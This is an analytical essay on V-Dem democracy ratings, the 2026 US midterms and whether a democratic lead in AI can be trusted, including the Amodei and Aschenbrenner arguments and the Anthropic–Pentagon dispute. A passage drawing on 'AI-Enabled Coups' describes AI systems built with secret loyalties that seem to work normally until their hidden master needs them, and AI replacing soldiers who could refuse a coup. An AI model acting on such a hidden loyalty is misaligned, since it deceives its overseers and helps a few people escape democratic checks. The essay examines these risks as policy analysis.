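V-Dem calls a recovery a *U-turn* if a substantial improvement begins within five years after the decline ends. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) treats the decline and the recovery as parts of one episode. A U-turn can come before or after a breakdown.

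Boese and colleagues (2021) separate two kinds of democratic resilience. A democracy can avoid decline altogether, or it can stop a decline before becoming an autocracy. Democracies have been much better at avoiding decline than at stopping it. More than half of today's democracies have had no substantial decline since 1994.

### How often declines reverse

| What researchers counted | Period | Share |
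|---|---|---|
| Declines in any country that became U-turns | 1900–2023 | 52% |
| The same, for recent decades only | roughly the past 25 to 30 years | about 70% |
| Declines in democracies that stopped before a breakdown | 1900–2023 | 11% |
| Declines in democracies that reversed after a breakdown | 1900–2023 | 46% |
| Declines under way in 2025 that began in democracies and have led to a breakdown | 2025 | 54% |

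The first figure comes from Nord (2025), who counted 198 declines and 102 U-turns. Both this rate and the 70 percent in the 2026 report cover autocracies as well as democracies. Thailand, for example, is in a U-turn now although it has been an autocracy throughout. Tunisia had what Nord and colleagues call a "technical" U-turn because President Kais Saied resumed holding elections after seizing power in 2021, though most parties boycotted them.

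The record is worse for declines that began in democracies. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of V-Dem's research on a European Commission website, reports that 11 percent avoided a breakdown. V-Dem's own policy brief reports that 46 percent broke down and then recovered. Recovering from a breakdown has therefore been about four times as common as avoiding one. Most of the democracies that avoided a breakdown did so in the last 30 years.

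The 70 percent figure also seems to leave out declines that are still going on. Nord and colleagues cite a count of 105 declines over the past 25 years, and 45 countries were still declining in 2024. Even if all 60 finished declines had reversed, that would be only 57 percent of the total. If the 70 percent applies only to finished declines, about 42 of the 105, or 40 percent, have reversed so far. The 70 percent rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a new decline will reverse, because long declines are the most likely to be left out of it.

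### How the rules change the breakdown rate

Of the 44 countries that V-Dem listed as declining in 2025, 28 were democracies when their declines began. Fifteen of those have since become autocracies, most recently Georgia and Mexico. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. Their own data give quite different rates under other reasonable rules:

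| Rule | Breakdowns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's list of current declines | 15 of 28 | 54% |
| Treating Mexico and Indonesia as democracies | 13 of 28 | 46% |
| Adding five democracies just short of the 0.1 threshold | 15 of 33 | 45% |
| Adding nine countries now in U-turns that started as democracies | 19 of 37 | 51% |
| The same 37, without the 13 whose outcome is still open | 19 of 24 | 79% |

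V-Dem marks Mexico and Indonesia as uncertain cases that could also count as democracies. Five countries fall just short of the threshold for a declining country: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Namibia, Portugal and Vanuatu. Each has come at least three-quarters of the way to it, and all are still democracies. A high threshold excludes mild declines, which are probably the easiest for a democracy to survive.

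The last two rows differ because of the 13 countries that are declining but have not broken down, including the United States, Britain and Italy. Counting them as survivors gives a breakdown rate of about half, and leaving them out raises it to about four in five. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, since V-Dem identified eight of these countries only this year or last and their declines may be far from over.

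The start and end dates of episodes also affect how many successes a country contributes. V-Dem's policy brief, published before the 2025 scores, lists the United States beside Brazil and Poland as a democracy that recently avoided a breakdown. Under V-Dem's rules, the decline in Trump's first term and the partial recovery under Joe Biden form one episode, and the decline since 2024 is a new one. A researcher who treated the years since 2016 as one long decline with a pause would not count the United States as a success.

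The definition of an episode matters even more. Our World in Data (2026) reports that only about 32 percent of the 680 episodes in an earlier version of the same dataset, covering 1900 to 2019, changed a country from a democracy to an autocracy or the reverse. But those 680 include improvements, and some changes, such as a democracy becoming more democratic, could not have moved a country from one category to the other.

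Studies that count only outright collapses find that democracy worldwide is in fairly good condition. Kaufman (2025) accepts this finding but notes that such studies miss the much larger number of declines that stop short of collapse. V-Dem's rates, by contrast, cover only countries that have already declined a lot, so they are little help in estimating the risk to an average democracy.

An 11 percent chance of avoiding a breakdown would be far too low an estimate for the United States, because old, rich democracies have hardly ever broken down. But almost none of them had lost 0.18 on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in a year, so their record is not closely comparable to the US case either.

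### Poland and Brazil

Poland's decline began in 2015 under Law and Justice, a national-conservative party that brought courts and public media under its influence. In 2023 voters replaced it with a coalition led by Donald Tusk. Poland's LDI rose from about 0.41 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2025, a gain of 0.23, which is about as large as the American loss since 2023.

Poland has only partly recovered and still scores lower than in 2015. V-Dem's experts see less censorship, less harassment of journalists and more independence for the highest courts, but Nord and colleagues say that some of the previous government's legacy has proved hard to undo. A new government can stop pressuring journalists at once, but replacing judges its predecessor appointed is harder, because simply removing them may break the law it wants to restore. Tusk also had to work with President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice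 who could veto his reforms. In 2025 voters elected Karol Nawrocki, whom the party had also backed, as the next president.

Brazil's decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 and sped up after Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018. It ended when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, with the support of nine parties, defeated Bolsonaro in 2022. The country's LDI rose from about 0.54 that year to 0.70 in 2025, slightly above Britain's score and not significantly different from Brazil's in 2015.

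Brazil's courts remained independent enough to act against Bolsonaro. They barred him from office in 2023 for abuse of power, two years before convicting him of plotting a coup. This may be one reason Brazil has recovered more fully than Poland, where the courts' own independence had to be restored. Two countries are too few to be sure, and Brazil's democracy had also declined less.

Besides Poland and Brazil, V-Dem lists Botswana, Guatemala and Lesotho as countries now recovering from a decline that did not end in democratic breakdown. In all but Lesotho, the turning point was an election that removed the government. Nord and colleagues find that recoveries usually start around the end of the first electoral cycle, with help from independent courts, a united opposition and large peaceful protests. In Guatemala, Bernardo Arévalo won the presidency in 2023 and took office despite repeated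 attempts to overturn the result. Guatemala's score is now slightly higher than before its decline.

### How long recoveries last

Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* reports on a V-Dem study from the early 2020s that identified eight countries as models of recovery. The 2026 report makes it possible to check on them:

- **Slovenia and Moldova** are declining again.
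- **Ecuador** has lost ground since 2022 and could soon qualify as declining.
- **The Maldives** started to slip after its 2023 election but is still more democratic than before its recovery.
- **Zambia** returned to being an electoral autocracy in 2025, although V-Dem marks the classification as uncertain.
- **South Korea** declined a second time and has mostly recovered.
- **Bolivia** is still recovering, and in 2025 its voters ended almost 20 years of rule by one party.
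- **North Macedonia** remains an electoral democracy, though only just.

Six of the eight therefore declined again within a few years. Other researchers found that, of the countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, nearly 90 percent failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years.

Democracy had first broken down in all such countries, which has not happened in the United States. But the American score followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, regaining half of its first-term loss by 2023 and beginning to fall again the next year. A change of government can end a decline without removing its causes, such as deep polarization or laws that give the executive too much discretion, and the next leader can use them.

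### Forecasts for the midterms

In March 2026, Nord and colleagues called the coming midterm elections "decisive" for American democracy. They worried about Trump's attempts to gain more control over elections, which the Constitution leaves mostly to the states. In January, for instance, FBI agents had searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, the focus of many of his false claims about the 2020 vote. Some observers also feared that even a fair election would matter less than usual, because Trump was governing largely without Congress.

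Forecasters on Metaculus expected Bright Line Watch's expert rating to drop from 60 to a record low of 51 by the end of the year. But their forecasts about specific events, which Bright Line Watch published in August, were much less pessimistic. They gave a 17 percent chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. Political scientists put it at 14 percent, after a correction for their usual pessimism, and estimates from three AI systems ranged from 26 to 42 percent. All of these forecasts gave a very low probability that anyone would keep a major candidate for statewide office off the ballot.

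Frances Lee, a political scientist at Princeton, was more optimistic than most of her colleagues. In September she published an article predicting that the elections would follow the normal midterm pattern, in which the president's party loses seats. She also predicted that new district maps would not protect the Republicans from an unpopular president, and that most losers would accept defeat. She called this "falsifiable optimism," because the results could prove her wrong within two months.

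### What happened in November

*What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026) reviewed those predictions six days after the vote. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century. The Democrats won the national popular vote by the largest margin since the 1970s. They took Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, where the party had largely stopped competing, and were likely to win another in Mississippi. Lee notes that the Republicans lost about as many seats as a president's party usually does when his approval rating is somewhat below 40 percent.

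**Redistricting.** Republicans lost their House majority despite the new district maps, and some of the maps made their losses worse. In North Carolina, Republican legislators had redrawn the districts to win 11 of the state's 14 House seats instead of 10. When Sides and Lee wrote, Democrats looked likely to win 10 of the 14.

A map drawn to win a party one more seat can make its other seats easier to lose, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that a state with 14 districts is evenly split between the parties, and that Republican mapmakers pack Democrats into a few districts that are 75 percent Democratic. With four such districts, the other ten are 60 percent Republican, and Democrats need to gain ten percentage points to win them. With only three, the other 11 are about 57 percent Republican, and a gain of seven points is enough for Democrats to win them all.

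The same example also shows why the maps are still a problem. If the vote were evenly split, Republicans would win 11 of the 14 seats. The 2026 result is good evidence that the maps could not withstand a very large swing, but weak evidence about their effect in a close election.

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which narrowed the Voting Rights Act, raised similar concern. Several states redrew their districts after the ruling, and many people expected this to reduce the number of Black members of Congress. Lee reports that the number looks likely to hold steady. In Alabama, the Black Democrat Shomari Figures won again even though the new map had cut the Black share of his district to 40 percent.

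Before the election, Trump said he would accept only "honest" results. Afterward he said he accepted the outcome, and he congratulated the Democrats. Losing candidates had generally conceded by the time Sides and Lee wrote, and the chair of the Mississippi Republican Party promised to accept a defeat there. A few very close races were still undecided. These are a harder test of whether losers will concede, because a candidate who loses by 15 points has little to gain from claiming fraud.

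**Public confidence.** The States United Democracy Center surveyed the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the election. The share who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47 to 54 percent. Nearly all of the change came from Democrats, whose confidence rose from 56 to 73 percent. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent, and independents' confidence hardly changed.

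Much of this is a *winner effect*: people trust an election more when their side wins. The overall rise is therefore weak evidence that officials ran the election well. It is more informative that Republicans lost only a little confidence after a heavy defeat, despite years of fraud claims from their own president. People also have more trust in the count of their own ballots. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 81 percent of those who voted for Republican candidates, and nearly all who voted for Democratic ones, were confident that officials had counted their vote accurately.

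The Metaculus forecast of 51 is still open because it concerns experts' ratings of democracy at the end of the year. A fall to a record low now looks unlikely. Three days after the vote, political scientists were describing the election as a success for democracy (Langfitt, 2026, *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*).

### Two readings of the result

Lee says she was, if anything, too cautious. An unpopular president's party lost power in Congress, as normally happens, and accepted the loss. In her view, the country is returning to the norm that losers accept the winner's right to govern, a norm that Trump and his supporters violated after the 2020 election.

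Her predictions were specific and public, so they deserve credit. But they were about elections, and the American election scores had not fallen in 2025. Someone worried mainly about Congress, the press or the Justice Department could have agreed with all of them. Before the vote, *The Economist* summarized her view as "American democracy is in good shape," a much broader claim than an election result alone can support.

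In *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, Brechenmacher (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agrees that voters can still hold a government to account. Brechenmacher lists other safeguards that held: states kept control of their elections, many lower courts ruled against the administration, most attempts to prosecute Trump's opponents failed, and many news organizations kept criticizing him.

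Other safeguards failed, and the election did not restore them. Brechenmacher points to Trump's firing of inspectors general, his family's profits from his office and a politicized Justice Department, and argues that elections alone rarely repair a democracy once it has started to break down. Some countries regularly vote their governments out and still suffer from corruption and weak institutions, because each new government leaves the same problems in place.

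The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* supports this argument. It overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts considered the ruling a threat to democracy. Congress cannot reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary law, so no midterm result could have restored that protection. However, the court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, and about three-quarters of the experts saw that ruling as good for democracy.

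Lee and Brechenmacher give similar reasons for the Republican defeat. Lee cites exit polls in which voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the war with Iran. Brechenmacher also emphasizes prices, the economy and the war, but adds that anger over corruption contributed. About six in ten voters thought Trump put his own interests above the country's, and seven in ten said Congress was not doing enough to check him. Brechenmacher warns against relying on the same combination of factors in future elections.

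Democracy requires only that voters can remove a government, whatever their reasons, so those reasons matter little for judging the 2026 election. They matter more for predicting the next one. If Americans punish high prices but not abuses of power, a president could weaken the courts and Congress without losing votes while the economy is strong. Argentina may be an example, where V-Dem has recorded a democratic decline under President Javier Milei since 2023, but he remained popular and his coalition clearly won the 2025 midterms.

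The American midterms also differ from the elections that started the recoveries in Poland and Brazil, which replaced the governments that had caused the decline. The same president remains in office until January 2029 and can veto most of what the new Congress passes. Congress can still investigate him and put conditions on spending, and the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees. That could slow or stop the decline, but a full recovery would probably have to wait for the 2028 election.

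### What the scores due in 2027 can show

V-Dem's next scores should appear in March 2027 and will describe conditions on December 31, 2026. The midterms can affect them mainly through the clean elections questions, which have been frozen since 2024. Coders will judge, among other things, government intimidation, voting irregularities, violence, the autonomy of election officials, and whether the election was free and fair overall.

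In their new answers, coders may give credit for an orderly vote that the losers accepted, but they may also lower the scores for intimidation and autonomy because of the FBI search in Georgia and the lawsuits over voter rolls. No clean elections question specifically covers turnout or district maps, though coders can consider the maps when they judge the election as a whole.

The Democratic victory cannot raise the score for legislative constraints published in 2027. That score describes December 31, 2026, and the new Congress does not meet until January 3, so coders will still be rating the Republican one. Any improvement from new investigations should first appear in March 2028. The election has no direct effect on freedom of expression, the courts or civil liberties, which get new scores every year.

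V-Dem's formulas give an idea of how much is at stake:

| Change from the 2025 scores | Earliest release | Resulting LDI |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.57 |
| Perfect score for clean elections | 2027 | about 0.61 |
| Legislative constraints back at the 2024 level | 2028 | about 0.62 |
| Both | 2028 | about 0.66 |

Even with both improvements, the United States would remain well below its 2024 LDI score of 0.75. But its score on the liberal component would rise to about 0.83, above the 0.8 that V-Dem requires of a liberal democracy. V-Dem might then classify the country as a liberal democracy again, even though it would have recovered less than half of its 2025 loss on the LDI.

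V-Dem would be slower to record a U-turn, because it identifies U-turns using only the EDI. The EDI does not include legislative constraints, so it would not rise even if Congress fully regained its power over the president. A perfect election score would raise the EDI by about 0.05, half of the 0.1 that V-Dem requires. The rest would have to come mostly from freedom of expression, which would need to rise from 0.73 to about 0.82. If the election score did not improve, freedom of expression would need to reach about 0.92, close to its level before the decline.

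## What the ratings imply for trust in a democracy that leads in AI

The best-known arguments for a democratic lead in AI depend on courts, legislatures and independent officials restraining the leading government. Some of those checks weakened more in 2025 than any other part of American democracy. This decline makes an American lead less reassuring, but it doesn't make a Chinese lead attractive, because China still scores far lower on every rating.

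### The argument for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy by itself, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. He proposes an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply of AI chips, builds powerful AI quickly and keeps the chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. He hopes that even a temporary advantage could become durable. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991," a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

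Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military case the same year in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, with the advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He also thinks a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that it still controls its systems, while one two months ahead probably wouldn't dare to.

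The argument has three premises:

1. A lead in AI may give a country lasting power over others.
2. Democratic checks restrain how a government uses that power.
3. The leading democracy keeps those checks for as long as it leads.

The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that a lead in AI would give anyone lasting power. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the strategy of racing for that lead fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so the winner could lose control too. Ratings of democracy cannot settle that dispute, but they are relevant to whether checks on power exist and last.

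Aschenbrenner puts the most trust in American checks on power. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, and he prefers this to leaving it with private companies. He points out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to. Courts, checks and balances, generals who refuse illegal orders, and other institutions and norms stop them, and he says these have stood the test of hundreds of years. He thinks the country will need government control "regardless of the Administration," which assumes that the checks will hold whoever is president.

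Amodei had become more cautious by early 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) ranks the actors he fears most, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of AI companies. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, but within limits, and compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects. He adds that some safeguards are "already gradually eroding in some democracies." He doesn't name any, but the American decline in 2025 was much faster than gradual.

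### How large the gap with China still is

For 2024, V-Dem gave China about 0.04 out of 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), and Freedom House gave it 9 out of 100. The United States scored 0.57 and 81 for 2025. The LDI gap between the two countries has narrowed from about 0.75 in 2023 to about 0.53. The United States would have to repeat its 2025 decline three more times to reach China's LDI score.

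American voters can still take power away from a governing party, which Chinese citizens have never been able to do to the Communist Party. In November 2026 Americans voted the president's party out of control of Congress, and the president accepted the result. Amodei also points to the Chinese government's existing uses of AI, including surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Someone who has to choose between these two governments has good reason to prefer the flawed democracy.

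However, these scores mostly measure how governments treat their own people, while the argument for a democratic lead is about power over the whole world. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs summarizes Amodei's view as "We (the Good Democracies) must stop Them (the Bad Autocracies)," and objects that the American government had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another.

A high democracy score is weaker evidence of restraint abroad than of restraint at home. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections and have limited access to American courts, so their main protection is Congress's control over war and spending. But Congress's V-Dem score fell more in 2025 than any other institution's, and the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 went ahead without congressional approval.

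### Which checks would restrain the use of AI

The University of Gothenburg, which hosts V-Dem, summarizes the American decline as a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. Its *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* (2026) adds that the liberal aspects of democracy, such as the rule of law and limits on the executive, fell most. Aschenbrenner trusts these same aspects to restrain a government with superintelligence.

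Amodei lists four uses of AI that could help a government seize or keep power. The table matches each one with the American checks that would have to stop it. The matching is rough, because most checks apply to more than one use.

| Use of AI | Main checks in the United States | What happened to them in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Courts, Congress, inspectors general | Judicial constraints fell slightly and legislative constraints fell sharply; Trump fired many inspectors general |
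| Mass propaganda | Independent news media | Freedom of expression fell to its lowest score since the end of the Second World War |
| Autonomous weapons against citizens | Limits on using troops at home, officers who refuse illegal orders | Trump sent troops in response to protests; the main ratings do not measure officers' willingness to refuse |
| AI advice on strategy | Congress's powers over war and spending | Legislative constraints fell to their lowest score in over 100 years |

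The courts are the strongest of these checks today, but they can only enforce the law as it stands. Amodei thinks the Constitution would probably allow the government to record every public conversation. Until recently that was a minor problem, because no agency could have listened to all the recordings. AI could transcribe and connect them, and estimate how loyal each citizen is. If Amodei is right about the Constitution, judges could not stop this unless Congress, the check that has weakened most, first made it illegal.

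Elections have held up best, but they happen only every two years and voters can only punish what they know about.

### The length of a lead and the speed of decline

The United States kept its technological lead from 2023 to the end of 2025 while losing more than a quarter of its score on the Liberal Democracy Index, so having the lead does not protect the checks that are supposed to make it safe.

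Suppose that one new capability turns out to be decisive, such as the ability to break into any computer system, and that the United States has it alone for seven months, its average lead over Chinese models in those years. If the seven months started at a random time, there would be only a 29 percent chance (7 ÷ 24) that they included a national election:

| How long the leader has the capability alone | Chance of a national election in that time | Chance of a presidential election in that time |
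|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8% | 4% |
| 7 months | 29% | 15% |
| 2 years | 100% | 50% |
| 3 years | 100% | 75% |

The next regular national election is in November 2028. If the seven months began in January 2027, they would end more than a year before Americans could vote on how their government had used the capability. The new Congress could investigate in the meantime, if it knew the capability existed.

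A longer lead gives voters more chances to act, but it also gives the checks more time to change. Amodei thinks denying chips to China can give democracies a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own. Poland gained 0.23 on the LDI in three years, and the United States lost 0.22 in two. So a country that leads for that long may be much more or much less democratic by the end.

Aschenbrenner's two-year lead has the same drawback. He wants it because it leaves time for safety work, and a two-month lead would leave almost none. But two years is half a presidential term, and most of the fall in Bright Line Watch's expert rating, which partly reflected fears about the future, happened within about three months of an election.

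### A worked example

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch's experts estimated a 35 percent chance that by 2032 the United States would have either unfair elections with weak checks on power or leaders whom voters could not remove. We can use this figure as an assumed chance that an unchecked government will end up controlling an American lead in AI.

Let the harm from a lasting lead by an autocracy be 100. Let the harm from an American government with working checks be 0, and the harm from an unchecked American government be *x*. The expected harm from an American lead is then 0.35 × *x*:

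| Harm from an unchecked American government (*x*) | Expected harm from an American lead | Expected harm from an autocratic lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 18 | 100 |
| 100 | 35 | 100 |
| 200 | 70 | 100 |
| 286 | 100 | 100 |

An autocratic lead would be the better bet only if an unchecked American government were almost three times as harmful as an autocratic one. Even a critic who considers the two equally harmful should prefer the American lead, because there is a 65 percent chance that the checks hold.

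A third option changes the result. Suppose an international agreement, or a rough balance between several countries, would have an expected harm of 20. If American checks were certain to hold, the American lead would still be best. If there is a 35 percent chance that they fail, it is best only if *x* is below 57. Someone who thinks an unchecked American government would be about as bad as an autocratic one should therefore prefer the third option.

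Amodei and Aschenbrenner both doubt that this third option would work. Amodei fears that a balance could leave the world split into autocratic blocs, each using AI to repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expects any treaty to collapse because a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. If they are right, the third option's harm is well above 20 and the American lead looks better again. The American ratings matter much more to readers who think an agreement is possible.

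The same numbers affect how much risk is worth taking to win. Suppose that moving faster, with less safety testing, raises the chance that the United States leads instead of China from 70 to 80 percent. If American checks were certain to hold, this would prevent 10 units of expected harm. If they had a 35 percent chance of failing and *x* were 100, it would prevent only 6.5. The extra speed would then be worth it only if it added less than 6.5 units of expected harm from accidents.

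The inputs are very uncertain. Of the 35 percent, 27 points are for the milder outcome, in which elections are tilted but the government might still lose one. If that outcome has a harm of 40 and the remaining 8 points have a harm of 100, the expected harm is about 19 instead of 35. The experts' past forecasts have also tended to be too pessimistic. But an American government with working checks could still do a lot of harm abroad. Raising its harm from 0 to 10 adds 6.5 to every figure in the middle column of the table.

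The experts were also forecasting American politics in general, and Bright Line Watch did not ask them to assume that the president would have superintelligence. If AI made it easier for a president to escape checks and raised the chance of failure to 60 percent, an American lead with *x* at 100 would have an expected harm of 60. That would still be better than a Chinese lead, but much worse than what most supporters of an American lead have in mind.

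### Governments that no longer need people's cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why AI might make checks easier to escape. Anyone who seizes power has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and those people can refuse. AI systems that do the same work could remove the need to ask them. The report describes three ways this could help a small group:

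- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone could build *secret loyalties* into AI systems, which would seem to work normally until the person they secretly serve needed them.
- A few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI, for example for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Two recent cases show how important it can be that soldiers, unlike robots that follow orders, may hesitate or refuse. Many of the soldiers whom South Korea's president sent to parliament in December 2024 were visibly reluctant to use force. In Brazil, according to testimony in Jair Bolsonaro's trial, the commanders of the army and air force refused to support his coup plot.

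Ratings of democracy do not capture this protection well. The LDI, for example, has no question about whether soldiers would obey an unlawful order. If a country automated its army and nothing else changed, its LDI could stay the same even though a coup had become much easier.

The evidence about recovery has the same problem, because it comes from countries whose rulers depended on other people. Many past declines in those countries reversed, and the old, rich democracies among them have almost never broken down. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point in Situational Awareness when he writes that no dictatorship has been permanent so far, but that a ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. This is hard to reconcile with his trust in American generals who refuse illegal orders, because if AI replaced the people who carry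 out a dictator's orders, it could also replace those generals' troops.

Staffan Lindberg, the political scientist who founded the V-Dem Institute, thinks American officials have already lost some independence. The San Francisco Bay Times quotes him accusing the Trump administration of "politicizing civil service and oversight bodies." Officials who owe their jobs to the president are less likely to refuse his orders, with or without AI. But even loyal officials can leak documents, resign or testify later, while software can do these things only if its makers design it to.

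### Secret programs, automated enforcement and company power

The ratings also miss government uses of AI that stay secret, because V-Dem's coders and Freedom House's analysts rely on what journalists, courts and officials reveal. Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness that neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. He suggests requiring the Senate to confirm the senior officials of a government AI project.

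Secrecy can also keep courts from acting. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. Four months later, the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing the extent of American surveillance. A rater scoring the United States that spring would have known much less than one scoring it that autumn, although the surveillance was the same.

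Automated enforcement could change a country in ways that current democracy ratings only partly cover. An immigration or tax agency could use AI to check every resident every day instead of investigating a few thousand cases a year. The laws would be the same, and courts could still hear every appeal. But enforcement would reach far more people, and a government could direct it at its critics without hiring more staff. Freedom House asks whether people can speak without fear of surveillance, so its score might fall once people noticed the checks. V-Dem asks about governments monitoring social media, but it does not use those questions in its Liberal Democracy Index.

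The ratings also cover little about who controls the AI companies. They include private owners mainly as a possible influence on the media. None of the main ratings measures whether a handful of executives control a technology that the government, the army and much of the public depend on.

Amodei, who runs an AI company, lists AI companies among the dangers and admits that this is awkward for him. They have large data centers, the best models and daily contact with millions of people, whom they could try to influence, but they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state. Aschenbrenner goes further in Situational Awareness and thinks that chief executives with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. They might not even need their employees' help, because AI would be doing most of the employees' work by then. He uses this to argue for government control, but if the government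 is losing the checks on its own power, that only moves the danger from the companies to the government.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

These questions arose in practice in a 2026 conflict involving Anthropic, which was already working closely with the government. The Decoder reported in January that critics of Amodei's essay pointed to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps immigration officials track migrants.

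In February the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it included similar limits.

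Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticizing it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

The government had a serious argument that in a democracy, elected leaders, not companies, decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier that can veto military operations has a lot of power nobody voted for. Aschenbrenner's case for government control rests on the same principle. But the government tried to keep other military suppliers from doing business with a company that had disagreed with it, which went much further than ending a contract and buying from a competitor.

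The dispute also shows how little written law there was to rely on. The two sides were arguing over contract terms because Congress had not clearly decided whether the government could use AI to analyze Americans' data in bulk. A company's terms of use are a weak substitute for a law, because the company can change them and the government can switch to a competitor, both without asking the public. The courts did act on the dispute within weeks.

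### Whether allies could restrain the United States

If American checks are less reliable than they were, other democracies might provide additional ones. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests bringing in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies, partly because they would act as a check on how the United States uses superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt committed to develop the atomic bomb together and not to use it against anyone without each other's consent.

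The precedent of American nuclear cooperation with Britain is not encouraging. In 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended the cooperation, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted. The United States was one of the world's most stable democracies at the time, but it no longer needed Britain as a partner.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a coalition whose members would share chips, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt specific safeguards against it. But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei does not explain what the others could do if the largest member broke the rules. The United States has about 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022, so expelling it would remove most of the coalition's capacity.

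Allies have some leverage through the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea produces much of the memory they need. Cutting off supplies would slow American AI, but it would also hurt the allies' economies, and chips already in American data centers would keep running.

A coalition might also be hard to build. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing about computing and energy than about political coalitions. He notes that export controls have loosened rather than tightened. The pool of possible members is also fairly small. According to Democracy Without Borders, only 7 percent of the world's people, about 600 million, live in what V-Dem classes as liberal democracies. A coalition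 that admitted only those countries would exclude the United States.

### Trust that depends on specific safeguards

Instead of trusting a country because it is a democracy, its citizens and allies could make their trust depend on particular rules. Amodei proposes several for the United States:

- **Autonomous weapons at home.** Congress would ban their use against Americans, including by the police.
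- **An off switch.** Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to their commanders. A court or legal panel might be able to turn them off.
- **Purchased data.** Agencies can now buy personal data from private companies and analyze it in bulk. Congress would close this loophole.
- **Equal access to AI.** People facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

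Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar measures for AI developers, including training models to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most powerful systems.

These safeguards are easier to verify than the general health of a democracy. An outsider can check whether Congress has closed the data loophole without relying on the subjective judgments of expert coders. An off switch held by someone other than the president could also restore part of the check that is lost when machines replace soldiers, who can refuse orders.

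But most of the safeguards depend on the institutions they are meant to support. A ban works only if the executive obeys it or a court can force it to. Congress had already passed laws on dismissing inspectors general and on spending the money it approves, and in 2025 the administration broke both. Safeguards inside the AI systems depend less on these institutions, but whoever controls the training can remove them. A president willing to blacklist a company over two contract terms might also demand a version of its model without the safeguards.

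The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 could start turning these proposals into law, though overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The most promising route is probably the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, during his last weeks in office, and Congress overrode him.
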